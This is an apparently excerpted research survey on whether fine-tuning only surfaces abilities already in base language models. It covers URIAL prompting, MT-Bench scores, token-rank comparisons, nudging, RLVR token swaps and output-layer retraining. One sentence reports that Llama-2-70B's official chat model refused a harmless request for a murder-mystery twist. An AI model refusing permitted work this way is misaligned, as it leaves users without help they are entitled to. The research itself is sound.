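A thousand examples are too few to teach a model chemistry, history and how to write a letter, so a fine-tuned model that can do all of these must have learned them in pretraining, and fine-tuning only brought them out. This argument is convincing for broad knowledge, but it fails as a general rule because a small number of examples can be enough to specify something new.

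Suppose a developer wants every reply written in a substitution cipher with one particular key. There are about $4\times10^{26}$ possible keys, so picking one takes 88 bits of information, and a page of enciphered text is enough to determine the key. A capable model might learn the cipher from a handful of examples. But even if the base model started writing in cipher, it would use that key only about once in $4\times10^{26}$ attempts. The behavior would take little information to specify, but by any reasonable threshold it would be absent from the base model.

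After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, Hewitt and colleagues' chess models answered questions about US states with chess games. The base model could surely write down chess moves, but it would hardly ever have replied to such a question with them. In the news experiment, 100 examples taught facts that were not in the pretraining data. Success with few examples therefore shows that specifying a behavior takes little information once you have the base model, but it doesn't show that the behavior had an appreciable probability before fine-tuning.

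A better argument starts by comparing what the examples contain with what the model does afterwards. If the model can do something the examples could not have taught, the ability came from somewhere else. LIMA's marketing plan meets this standard. So do the results from Hewitt and colleagues, whose models could match a response to a request even though their training never paired the two. LIMA's refusals are harder to classify, because 13 examples demonstrated refusing.

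Steady improvement with more data doesn't reliably show that a model has gained a new capability, either. Raghavendra and colleagues treat it as evidence of one, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure added information by program length, which can stay small even when the training set is large.

### Instruction data inside pretraining

All of this assumes a clear distinction between pretraining on ordinary text and fine-tuning on demonstrations of an assistant, and that distinction has blurred. Hewitt and colleagues noted in 2024 that it was becoming common for developers to include instruction data in pretraining, and that their own results would be less surprising if their base models had been trained on such data. They had no guarantee that Llama 2 had not been, so they added OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally included any. The two models gave similar results.

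The word "intentionally" matters because by 2023 people had posted so many ChatGPT conversations online that Gudibande and colleagues could collect their whole conversational training set without querying ChatGPT. Anyone who gathers web text after that date is likely to pick up some of these conversations unless they filter them out. Even older web text has plenty of questions followed by helpful answers, including those on Stack Exchange and wikiHow, which supplied 600 of LIMA's 1,000 examples.

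If a base model has already seen many instructions with good responses, it's no surprise that 1,000 more are enough to make it an assistant. The hypothesis would still be true as worded, since the ability would come from pretraining. But it would tell us little about what models can learn from predicting ordinary text, because the developers would have moved part of the fine-tuning to an earlier stage. This doubt applies less to LIMA's base model, which dates from early 2023, than to later ones. Researchers could resolve it by training two base models on the same text, adding the instruction data to only one, and then fine-tuning both on the same thousand examples.

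## Turning an untuned model into an assistant with a prompt

Fine-tuning on even a thousand examples changes a model's weights, so training may have added something the base model lacked. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so if a base model acts as an assistant when given the right prompt, any ability its responses show was already in the model or in the prompt, which is usually short enough to read. Researchers call this approach in-context alignment.

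### The URIAL prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known prompt of this kind, URIAL, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They based its style partly on a comparison of next-token predictions before and after fine-tuning. The prompt has 1,011 tokens and is the same for every question.

The prompt opens with a system text that Lin and colleagues adapted from the one for Meta's fine-tuned Llama 2. The text introduces a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, with each question under the heading "Query" and each response under "Answer". It describes the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, specifies detailed, well-structured answers in an engaging tone, and allows the assistant to decline controversial requests.

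Three worked examples come next. In the first, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant sympathizes, declines, and suggests talking to someone or reporting the theft. The other two questions are how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are. Both answers have a friendly opening, a numbered list of briefly explained items, and a closing remark. Lin and colleagues restyled the answers to resemble ChatGPT's; a plain answer to the energy question might just list "Solar energy, wind energy" and so on. The user's real question goes at the end, under the same kind of heading, and the base model continues the document.

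A simple way to see why this could work is to treat the model's response $y$ to a question $q$ as a mixture over the kinds of document $c$ that the question might belong to:

$$p(y\mid q)=\sum_c p(c\mid q)\,p(y\mid c,q).$$

A bare question might come from an exam paper, a forum or a list of similar questions. Putting three polite question-and-answer pairs before it makes one kind of document much more likely than the others. On this view, the prompt changes how likely each kind of document is, but the model must have learned during pretraining what a good answer looks like in such a document.

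Lin and colleagues tested the prompt on 800 ordinary instructions and 200 that tried to draw out harmful responses. GPT-4 graded the ordinary ones for helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the rest for safety. The average scores out of 5 were:

| Base model | Plain template | URIAL | Official fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
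| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The plain template only marks where the question ends and the answer should begin. For Llama-2-7B, adding examples in a plain style raised the average score to 3.18. Examples picked from a pool of 800,000 for their similarity to each question raised it to 3.72. URIAL's three fixed examples did better than either, so style seems to have mattered more than relevance. Replacing URIAL's examples with three different restyled ones left Mistral-7B's score almost unchanged, at 4.64.

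Safety improved most, from 1.57 to 4.29 for Llama-2-7B, but the prompt both describes and demonstrates refusing. The rise in accuracy from 3.14 to 4.16 is better evidence of existing knowledge, because the prompt's facts about renewable energy and police interviews don't help with most of the 800 questions. Part of that rise may be an effect of style, as with the ratings that Gudibande and colleagues examined.

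URIAL's two wins are also partly due to faults in the fine-tuned models. Llama-2-70B's official version refused a harmless request for a twist in a murder mystery, and Mistral's denied that Facebook had changed its corporate name, a question the prompted base model answered correctly. The test also has little room to separate the strongest models, since GPT-4 scored about 4.80, barely above the prompted Llama-2-70B. Lin and colleagues did not recommend replacing fine-tuning everywhere, and thought coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need it.

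### A second test, with follow-up questions

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried URIAL on more base models, including GPT-4-Base. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 grades each response from 1 to 10.

| Base model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | URIAL, average | Fine-tuned, first turn | Fine-tuned, second turn | Fine-tuned, average |
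|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 6.67 | 7.31 | 6.39 | 6.85 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.11 | 7.37 | 7.03 | 7.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 4.65 | 5.75 | 8.29 | 7.42 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 6.40 | 8.96 | 8.51 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 5.04 | 6.50 | 8.96 | 9.03 | 8.99 |

On the first turn, URIAL still beats the official versions of the two models on which Lin and colleagues reported wins. It falls well behind on the newer Llama models and GPT-4. The second turn accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall for Llama-3-70B and about four fifths for GPT-4-Base.

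The prompt explains a good part of the second-turn gap, because none of URIAL's examples contains a follow-up question. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o extend the three examples to two exchanges each, and Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn examples under a separate label raised it to 6.71. The official fine-tuned model scores 7.73, so the better prompt closed more than half the gap. LIMA had a similar weakness until its developers added 30 dialogues.

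The first-turn scores are harder to interpret. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the base model's score with URIAL rose only from 7.61 to 7.71, while the score of Meta's fine-tuned version rose from 7.37 to 8.96. The newer post-training may have added ability, or the newer base model may have had more ability that a fixed prompt from 2023 failed to bring out.

### Decoding settings and shuffled answers

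Zhao and colleagues then took the prompt apart, mostly using Mistral-7B-v0.2. Dropping the system text made no significant difference to the MT-Bench scores, so the examples were doing the work. (They did not test safety, where the system text might matter more.)

They also found that much of the performance came from how the program picks tokens. The main setting is the temperature, a number that divides the network's scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. At a temperature of one, the program draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities. As the temperature approaches zero, it always picks the most likely token. URIAL's code uses a temperature of zero and a penalty on tokens that have already appeared. With these settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, against 7.00 with URIAL. Higher temperatures hurt the base model badly but made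 little difference to the fine-tuned one.

Small risks add up over a long response. If each token carried a 1% risk of sending the text off course, only about 13% of 200-token responses would stay on course. Always picking the most likely token (a temperature of zero) removes much of that risk, and fine-tuning can do the same by concentrating probability on good tokens, which is a plain form of reweighting. But decoding can't explain all of URIAL's success, because Lin and colleagues also used a temperature of zero with the plain template, and Llama-2-7B still averaged only 2.90 out of 5.

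To find out what the base models took from the examples, Zhao and colleagues broke the link between questions and answers. These are the first-turn scores with URIAL's three examples, where the small difference from 6.61 in the first row reflects variation in GPT-4's grading:

| Contents of the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
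| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Same answers, each under the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Answers to other questions of the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Answers to questions from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Answers alone worked almost as well as correct pairs, which fits Hewitt and colleagues' results from tuning on responses alone.

But when the prompt paired questions with the wrong answers, the models did worse than with no examples, apparently because they treated the mismatch as part of the pattern to continue. With six examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 when each answer was under the right question and 2.13 when each answer was moved to the next question. The weights were identical in both tests, so the prompt alone can cause a very low score.

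### More examples, and tuning on the same ones

Zhao and colleagues tried prompts with more than three examples, drawn at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 instructions and responses generated with a strong language model. First-turn scores improved up to somewhere between 10 and 30 examples and then leveled off. Llama-3.1-8B can take more than 200 examples in one prompt, but its score declined slightly past 100.

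Choosing the examples carefully improved scores more. The team tried 100 candidates as a fourth example and kept the best, then repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. The fourth example raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61, and the next two raised it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the official fine-tuned version. Some of this gain is probably overfitting, since the team chose the examples by their MT-Bench scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test, the extra examples helped Llama but gave mixed results for Mistral.

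Comparing these prompts with official fine-tuned models doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of data. So the team also fine-tuned the base models on SkillMix examples, in the same numbers as in the prompts. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, prompting and SFT gave nearly the same first-turn scores with up to 50 examples, and SFT kept improving beyond that. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better from 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompted score. Mistral's similar scores with as few as three examples suggest that both methods may bring out something the model already had.

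Prompting and SFT differ more on follow-up questions. Each SkillMix example contains a single exchange. As the number of examples grew, second-turn scores rose with SFT but fell with prompting, eventually below those of the base model without examples. One explanation is that a long run of single exchanges in a prompt is strong evidence that the next answer should look the same, whereas SFT instills a broader habit of answering. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a base model can infer the response style from a prompt but gets too weak a signal to learn much more from it.

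### Imitating a particular fine-tuned model

A prompted base model could earn a good grade without giving the same answers as its fine-tuned version. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the responses directly, using 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended questions from the LIMA dataset.

They reduced each response to its set of distinct word stems, leaving out common words such as "the", and measured the overlap between two sets $A$ and $B$ by their Jaccard similarity:

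$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Two responses with 100 stems each, 50 of them shared, have a similarity of 50/150, or 0.33.

Lake and colleagues first found that fine-tuning made responses to the contested questions more alike. The average similarity between two responses was 0.17 for the Llama 2 base model and 0.36 for Llama 2 Chat, the official fine-tuned version. Most of the material that disappeared was of little use, though. GPT-4 usually rated a base response as unhelpful when it contained material that the chat model's response left out. The base model tended to answer yes or no, while the chat model more often presented both sides in one much longer response. They describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different views appear in different samples, to Overton pluralism, where a single response covers the range of reasonable views.

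This fits the knowledge reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis well. It fits the probability reading less obviously, because a response that combines points from several base responses isn't simply one of them made more likely. Whether it fits depends on whether the base model can also write the combined response.

The team sampled five responses from the prompted base model and recorded how similar the closest one was to a response from the chat model. On the contested questions, this score averaged 0.11 with a plain template and 0.24 with URIAL. It rose to 0.26 when the chat model's own answers replaced the human-written ones in URIAL, and to 0.27 when the prompt used the chat model's answers to three similar questions.

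The last prompt also gave the base model hints about content, in the form of a GPT-4 summary of the chat model's response to the question. The similarity between the two models' responses rose to 0.31, fairly close to the 0.36 between the chat model's own responses. On the LIMA questions, the two figures were 0.33 and 0.34. Lake and colleagues conclude that examples plus hints make a base model's outputs as similar to the fine-tuned model's outputs as the fine-tuned model's outputs are to each other.

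The summary gives away part of the answer. In the renewable-energy example, it names all ten energy sources used as headings in the full response. A base model that simply expands such a list will share many words with the original, and the team measured word overlap. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' method would count the length of these hints as part of what it takes to get the behavior.

The comparison also favors the base model because its 0.31 is the best of five attempts, while the chat model's 0.36 is an average over pairs of its responses. The base model's average with hints is 0.25. Lake and colleagues argue that an ability exists in a model if a prompt can "consistently" evoke it, but a best-of-five score is a weaker test.

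In the paper's own results, Mistral's fine-tuned model, which a different company built from a different base model, has a best-of-five similarity of 0.25 to Llama 2 Chat on the same questions, even though its responses are less than half as long. Without hints, the prompted Llama 2 base model scores between 0.24 and 0.27. So examples alone make the base model about as similar to Llama 2 Chat as another competent assistant is. The claim that it matches Llama 2 Chat specifically depends on the hints.

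The quality of the responses doesn't depend on them. On the contested questions, GPT-4 graded the base model's helpfulness at 2.21 with the plain template, 4.41 with the chat model's answers to similar questions, and 4.38 with hints. Llama 2 Chat scored 4.78. The objection therefore weakens the claim that the outputs are nearly identical, but not the claim that the base model could already write long, balanced and mostly helpful answers.

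### Work from 2025 and 2026

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) extended the comparison from chat to set tasks. They fine-tuned 90 models on instructions made from existing language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then compared these models, given no examples, to the base models, given examples in the prompt. The same tasks tended to be easy for both. On tasks unlike the training data, fine-tuned models beat chance only where their base models could do so with examples.

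The team concludes that pretraining limits both kinds of model. This is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. A correlation across tasks would also appear if fine-tuning added some ability on every task, since hard tasks would stay hard. On the unfamiliar tasks, all the setups performed much like the base model without examples, which was near chance, so their results agree mostly because they all failed. The base models were Llama 2 and Mistral, with 7 to 13 billion weights, and the fine-tuning involved no reinforcement learning. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also argue that their findings make worries about an existential threat from language models look overstated. But a limit set by pretraining can still be high, and it can rise as developers pretrain better models.

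Assistant conversations in the pretraining data complicate prompting results as much as they do fine-tuning results. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out such contamination in base models like Llama and Mistral, and compares the older davinci-002 to steel made before atomic testing, which is free of radioactive fallout.

The layout of the examples can also affect comparisons between training stages. To account for this, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) prompts the base versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 with the same three examples in two forms, with and without their original lists and emphasis. Comparing the outputs can show how much of a base model's apparent style is copied from the prompt.

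### What a successful or failed prompt proves

A prompt can fail to bring out an ability that a base model has. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tests base models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with four worked examples in the prompt. Qwen3-14B-Base solved 52.3% of the problems this way. When its response had to begin with "Alright,", it solved 83.0%. Across four Qwen3 and Olmo base models, short cues like this raised scores by 16 to 43 percentage points.

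"Alright," contains no mathematics. Even choosing it from all possible pairs of tokens in a 100,000-token vocabulary would convey only about 33 bits of information. The hint objection is therefore weak, and the extra 31 points must reflect ability the base model already had. A researcher who had tested only the standard four-example prompt could easily have credited that ability to post-training.

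Fine-tuned Olmo models gained almost nothing from a cue under their usual format, as one would expect if post-training had already made such openings routine. But changing the prompt can hide ability in a trained model too. After reinforcement learning, an Olmo model with 32 billion weights solved 89.7% of the problems with its training prompt. With a different prompt it solved 54.3%, and adding a cue raised that to 92.4%.

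The prompt's format alone can make a model fail. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when the prompt used the special markers of a chat format, so the comparison had to use plain text that asked the model to answer a question. Badly chosen examples can also hurt performance. In *MedUPS* (2026), a study of diagnosis in uncommon medical cases, including five examples lowered the accuracy of every open model, and the trained models outperformed their starting models however many examples the prompt contained. This doesn't establish that training added an ability, because the examples gave only answers, with no reasoning, and *MedUPS* treats the result as a lower bound on what prompting could achieve.

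A successful prompt is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. If a prompt gets a base model to do something without supplying the ability itself, the model had that ability before any fine-tuning. Success doesn't show that the behavior was likely without the prompt, so it supports the knowledge reading more directly than the probability reading. If a prompt fails, the ability may be missing, or the examples, format, decoding settings or first word may be wrong. Failure is better evidence that the ability is missing when researchers have searched harder for a prompt that works, but it is never proof. After Zhao and colleagues searched for good examples, Llama-3.1-8B still had a first-turn gap of about half a point. Meta's post-training may have added the missing ability, or a better prompt might bring it out. A score obtained by prompting is therefore a lower bound on what a base model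 can do.

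## Comparing next-token predictions before and after fine-tuning

A prompted base model and a fine-tuned model write different responses, so comparing them requires a grader or a rough measure such as word overlap. Lin and colleagues, who designed the URIAL prompt, also compared models more directly by having both predict the same text one token at a time. The two models' predictions matched on most tokens. This is good evidence about where a fine-tuned model's facts come from, but much weaker evidence about how likely the base model was to write the response.

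### Ranking the fine-tuned model's tokens

Lin and colleagues had a fine-tuned model answer questions, picking its most likely token at every step. For each position in a response, they gave the base model the question and the response up to that point, and checked where it ranked the fine-tuned model's token among all possible next tokens. They called the position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if fourth or lower.

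The researchers compared Llama-2-7B with its official chat version on 1,000 questions. The base model ranked 77.7% of the chat model's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three, and the remaining 7.8% counted as shifted. They also compared Llama 2 with Vicuna, a version fine-tuned by SFT alone, and Mistral-7B with its official SFT version. They report a shifted share of 5% to 7% across the three pairs, but elsewhere they give 5% to 8%, which fits the 7.8% better.

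The shifted tokens were mostly words that set an answer's tone or layout, such as "Thank", "Hello", "Here" and "Remember", or words used in warnings and refusals, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". Factual words were mostly unshifted. In a response about the Chihuahua, for example, the base model's first choices included the breed's name and details of its weight and length. Lin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches an assistant's style and that the knowledge comes from the base model. The argument is convincing for facts like these, because a base model that knew nothing about Chihuahuas would be very unlikely to rank the right weight first.

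### Why the models agree more as a response goes on

The two models' predictions also became more similar as the response went on. The KL divergence between them fell, and the base model's probability for the chosen token rose, approaching 1 near the end. Soon after the fifth token, the chosen token's average rank in the base model was below 5, where 1 is the most likely token. Lin and colleagues infer that fine-tuning matters most for the opening of the response.

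Part of this decline probably has nothing to do with fine-tuning. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many plausible next tokens a model has to choose from as it writes. Their measure, the branching factor, is

$$B=e^{\bar H},$$

where $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the next-token distribution in nats. A branching factor of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response.

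But the branching factor also tended to fall over the course of the response in base models, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the earlier text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. A model generally becomes more certain as it generates more text, and two models will tend to make the same prediction where the preceding text leaves little doubt about the next token, regardless of what fine-tuning has changed.

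The decline doesn't hold for reasoning models either. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang et al., 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with much smaller Qwen models on mathematics and science questions. The share of positions where the models' top predictions differed fell to about 20% early in the response, then rose and stayed around 30%. Most differences came at the start of sentences, with words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Model size is a confounder, but a small reasoning model's predictions matched the large one's much more closely throughout, so size alone doesn't explain the rebound.

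Li and colleagues describe these words as stylistic, but also conclude that reasoning ability is less superficial than instruction following. The label "stylistic" is doubtful here because a word that carries no facts can still change the reasoning that follows. Inserting "Wait" was enough to raise the contest score of Muennighoff and colleagues' model.

### The base model gets someone else's opening

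In Lin and colleagues' procedure, the fine-tuned model writes the response, and the base model ranks possible next tokens at each position. At position 50, the base model's context includes the 49 response tokens that the fine-tuned model wrote. Its ranking therefore shows how it would continue the fine-tuned model's response, not how it would respond on its own.

Lin and colleagues note that the base model can answer fluently once it is given the words "Thank you for asking! The". This is good evidence that the base model contains the knowledge needed to answer, just as a successful prompt is, but it doesn't show that the base model would have begun that way. If it would usually have continued the question with another question, the two models' agreement on later tokens was measured in a context that the base model rarely produces on its own.

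Some agreement is also nearly automatic. In a response about who created Superman, once the text reads "Joe Sh", almost any competent language model will continue with "uster". Lin and colleagues' figure of 77.7% should therefore be compared with a baseline, and Li and colleagues' results provide a rough one. After the opening, a Qwen base model with 1.5 billion weights had the same top prediction as the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at about 70% to 80% of positions, even though the small model is far worse at mathematics. The two studies used different texts, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but Li and colleagues' results show that two models can agree on most tokens and still differ greatly in ability.

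### Ten unlikely tokens

Counting tokens also treats every position as equally important. In the Superman response, the chat model called the creators "American comic book artists", while the base model's first choice was "writers". The chat model gave "American" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%, so this disagreement hardly matters. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin et al., 2025) includes a more serious case, a word problem about the cost of some pastries. Llama 2's base and chat models had different first choices at 15 positions in the chat model's answer. Most of these concerned wording or layout, but at one of them the base model preferred an 8 where the chat model wrote a 6. The correct total was $694, so the 8 would have made the answer wrong.

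Small differences also compound. Take a 200-token response in which 5% of the tokens, or ten, are shifted, and suppose the base model gives each of those ten a probability of 2%, given the text before it. The probability that it makes all ten choices is

$$0.02^{10}\approx 10^{-17},$$

or about one in a hundred thousand trillion. The base model could agree perfectly at the other 190 positions and still almost never write this response.

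An appendix to *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) shows that the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses is also the sum of their expected divergences at each position. If the fine-tuned model gives a probability near 1 to a token to which the base model gives 2%, that position contributes about $\ln 50\approx 3.9$ nats. Ten such positions contribute about 39 nats. Although this averages only about 0.2 nats per token over a 200-token response, under the reweighting formula the response would need a reward advantage of about $39\beta$ over the alternatives to reach a probability of 50%.

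However, this calculation covers only one exact response, and many others would work as well. For example, the response could use "Of course" instead of "Sure". Suppose the suitable tokens at each of the ten positions have a combined probability of 40% in the base model. The probability of choosing a suitable token at all ten positions is then $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000, and a prompt such as URIAL could raise it much further. The same 5% of shifted tokens could therefore occur whether the base model gives that type of response fairly often or practically never.

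Comparing ranks also misses changes in probability. If the base model gives its top token a probability of 50% and the fine-tuned model gives the same token 99%, the method counts that token as unshifted. The difference has no effect at a temperature of zero, but a base model that samples its tokens will almost certainly choose a different token at least once over a hundred such positions.

### Letting a small model supply the uncertain words

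A better test of whether a few tokens matter is to change them and observe the effect. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) had a large base model write a response, but a small chat model supplied a word whenever the base model's most likely token had a low probability (below 40% for Llama 2). The small model supplied about 10% of the tokens.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model Llama-2-70B solved 10.0% without worked examples, and the 7-billion-parameter chat model solved 25.5%. Together they solved 46.2%, close to the 48.5% of the official 70-billion-parameter chat model. Since the pair did much better than the small model alone, a good part of the ability must have come from the base model. The opening words seem to have mattered. In one example from Fei and colleagues, the base model alone immediately gives a wrong answer, while the pair starts with "Sure, I'd"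 and "So, let's", works through the problem and gets it right.

For Gemma 2, the small chat model solved 63.8% of the problems on its own, the pair solved 74.6%, and the large chat model solved 85.4%. The small model may have contributed much of the pair's mathematical ability as well as its style, and the pair still scored about 11 points below the large chat model.

Fei and colleagues also found that the base model's uncertainty predicts where fine-tuning changes the top-ranked token. When Llama-2-70B's most likely token had a probability below 10%, the chat model ranked a different token first more than 90% of the time. Across the models they analyzed, the base model gave no token a probability above 50% at about 11% of positions, but these positions included over 80% of those where the top-ranked token changed. This fits the reweighting view fairly well, because fine-tuning mostly changes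 predictions where the base model had no clear first choice.

### Swapping tokens after reinforcement learning

Meng and colleagues applied a similar test to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it, one trained with SimpleRL and the other with DAPO. SimpleRL keeps the trained model fairly close to the base model. DAPO has no KL penalty and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster.

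They measured the difference at each position with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution $p$ and $q$ from their midpoint $m=(p+q)/2$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m).$$

The divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ for distributions with no token in common. On the trained models' answers to the 2024 AIME problems, it was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

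These figures use a sampling setting that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 70%. If the base model gives a token 71% and the trained model gives it 99%, both keep only that token and the measured divergence is zero, so the setting hides some sharpening. Meng and colleagues repeated the analysis on estimates of the full distributions and still found that large changes were rare.

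For the swaps, the base model wrote the answer, and a program compared the two models' predictions at every position. Where the divergence exceeded a threshold, the next token came from the trained model. In the reverse test, the trained model wrote the answer and the base model supplied tokens at the high-divergence positions. The table counts only swaps that changed the token:

| AIME 2024 test | Tokens changed per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
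|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens into base model | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| Base tokens into SimpleRL model | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO tokens into base model | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| Base tokens into DAPO model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Replacing about 4% of the base model's tokens with SimpleRL's is enough to match SimpleRL's accuracy, and replacing about 5% of SimpleRL's tokens with the base model's removes the whole gain. Replacing tokens at random positions did little, so the choice of positions matters. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of swaps, which suggests that the gain comes from many separate decisions. Most of the base model's substitute tokens looked reasonable in context but led to faulty reasoning.

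The base model can evidently write most of a good solution, but replacing a few dozen well-chosen tokens helps it a lot. In an answer of roughly 1,000 tokens, the choice of which 38 to replace can carry more than 200 bits of information, while an AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, takes only about 10. The trained model wasn't encoding the answer in that choice, but the program had to consult it at every position to decide which tokens to replace, and the base model doesn't have that guidance when it writes alone.

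### Were the promoted tokens already likely?

Meng and colleagues then checked how the base model had ranked the trained model's most probable token at positions with a divergence above 0.1. The token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. They conclude that RLVR mostly redistributes probability among tokens that already had appreciable probability in the base model.

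This strongly supports the reweighting view for single tokens, but it doesn't carry over directly to whole solutions because of the compounding described above. If the base model gave each of SimpleRL's 38 tokens a probability of 30%, it would make all 38 choices about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. But the base model already solves 8% of the problems on average without any swaps, so it must have other ways to reach a correct answer. Sampling many answers to each problem measures more directly how often it reaches one.

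The rare promotions may also have a disproportionately large effect. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with DAPO but kept it from sampling the least likely tokens during training. Even a mild filter, which kept the tokens that made up the top 95% of the probability at each position, substantially reduced the gains, and stricter filters reduced them further. The experiment shows that training relied on choices the model seldom made, but it doesn't prove that the rarest promoted tokens were responsible, because the filter may also have made the model explore less in general.

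SFT changed the predictions more than RLVR did. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 reasoning examples taken from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The resulting model had more high-divergence positions than the DAPO model, with differences spread across the whole response, and it promoted more tokens from outside the base model's top three. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which used Lin and colleagues' ranks on reasoning and mathematics tests, reports that both methods worked but that reinforcement learning with GRPO changed the base model's token distribution substantially less than SFT did.

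One reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward tokens the model samples, whereas SFT trains on whatever text the developer supplies. The size of the shift from SFT therefore depends partly on how much that text differs from the base model's own writing, and DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning differs a good deal. These comparisons don't show that SFT always changes a model more than reinforcement learning, or that the extra changes make the model more capable.

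### Retraining only the output layer

Chen and colleagues tried to separate restyling from deeper changes by limiting which part of the network could learn. A language model's many layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. The output layer, a single matrix $W$, then turns $h$ into a score for every token, $z=Wh$. They froze everything in the Llama 2 base model except this matrix and trained a correction to it, so that the scores became

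$$z=(W+\Delta W)\,h.$$

The correction was trained to match the official chat model's next-token distribution, with the KL divergence between the two models' predictions as the loss. It can change which token the model picks for a given hidden state, but not how the earlier layers process the text. Chen and colleagues call whatever this method can capture "superficial knowledge".

They trained on questions from four datasets and tested on separate questions from the same four. The columns in their results measure different things. For GSM8K, a program checks whether the last number in the response is correct. For ToxiGen, a set of prompts about social groups, a classifier scores how toxic the response is. For AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, a GPT model grades each response from 1 to 5, and the harm rate is the share of responses that get the worst grade. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions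 that invite common misconceptions, two fine-tuned models judge whether the response is both truthful and informative.

| Llama 2 model | GSM8K accuracy | Toxicity score | Harm rate | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 0.77 | 66% | 34% |
| 7B with URIAL | 4.9% | 0.00 | 7% | 41% |
| 7B tuned on LIMA | 5.8% | 0.86 | 84% | 42% |
| 7B with new output layer | 14.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 66% |
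| 7B official chat | 23.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 0.85 | 80% | 23% |
| 13B with URIAL | 17.7% | 0.00 | 5% | 50% |
| 13B tuned on LIMA | 11.4% | 0.91 | 82% | 51% |
| 13B with new output layer | 22.6% | 0.00 | 0% | 55% |
| 13B official chat | 32.4% | 0.00 | 0% | 71% |

The new output layer matched the chat model on toxicity and harm. On GSM8K, it recovered 53% of the chat model's gain at 7 billion weights and 62% at 13 billion. On TruthfulQA, it recovered 94% at 7 billion and 67% at 13 billion, though that test had only 100 questions.

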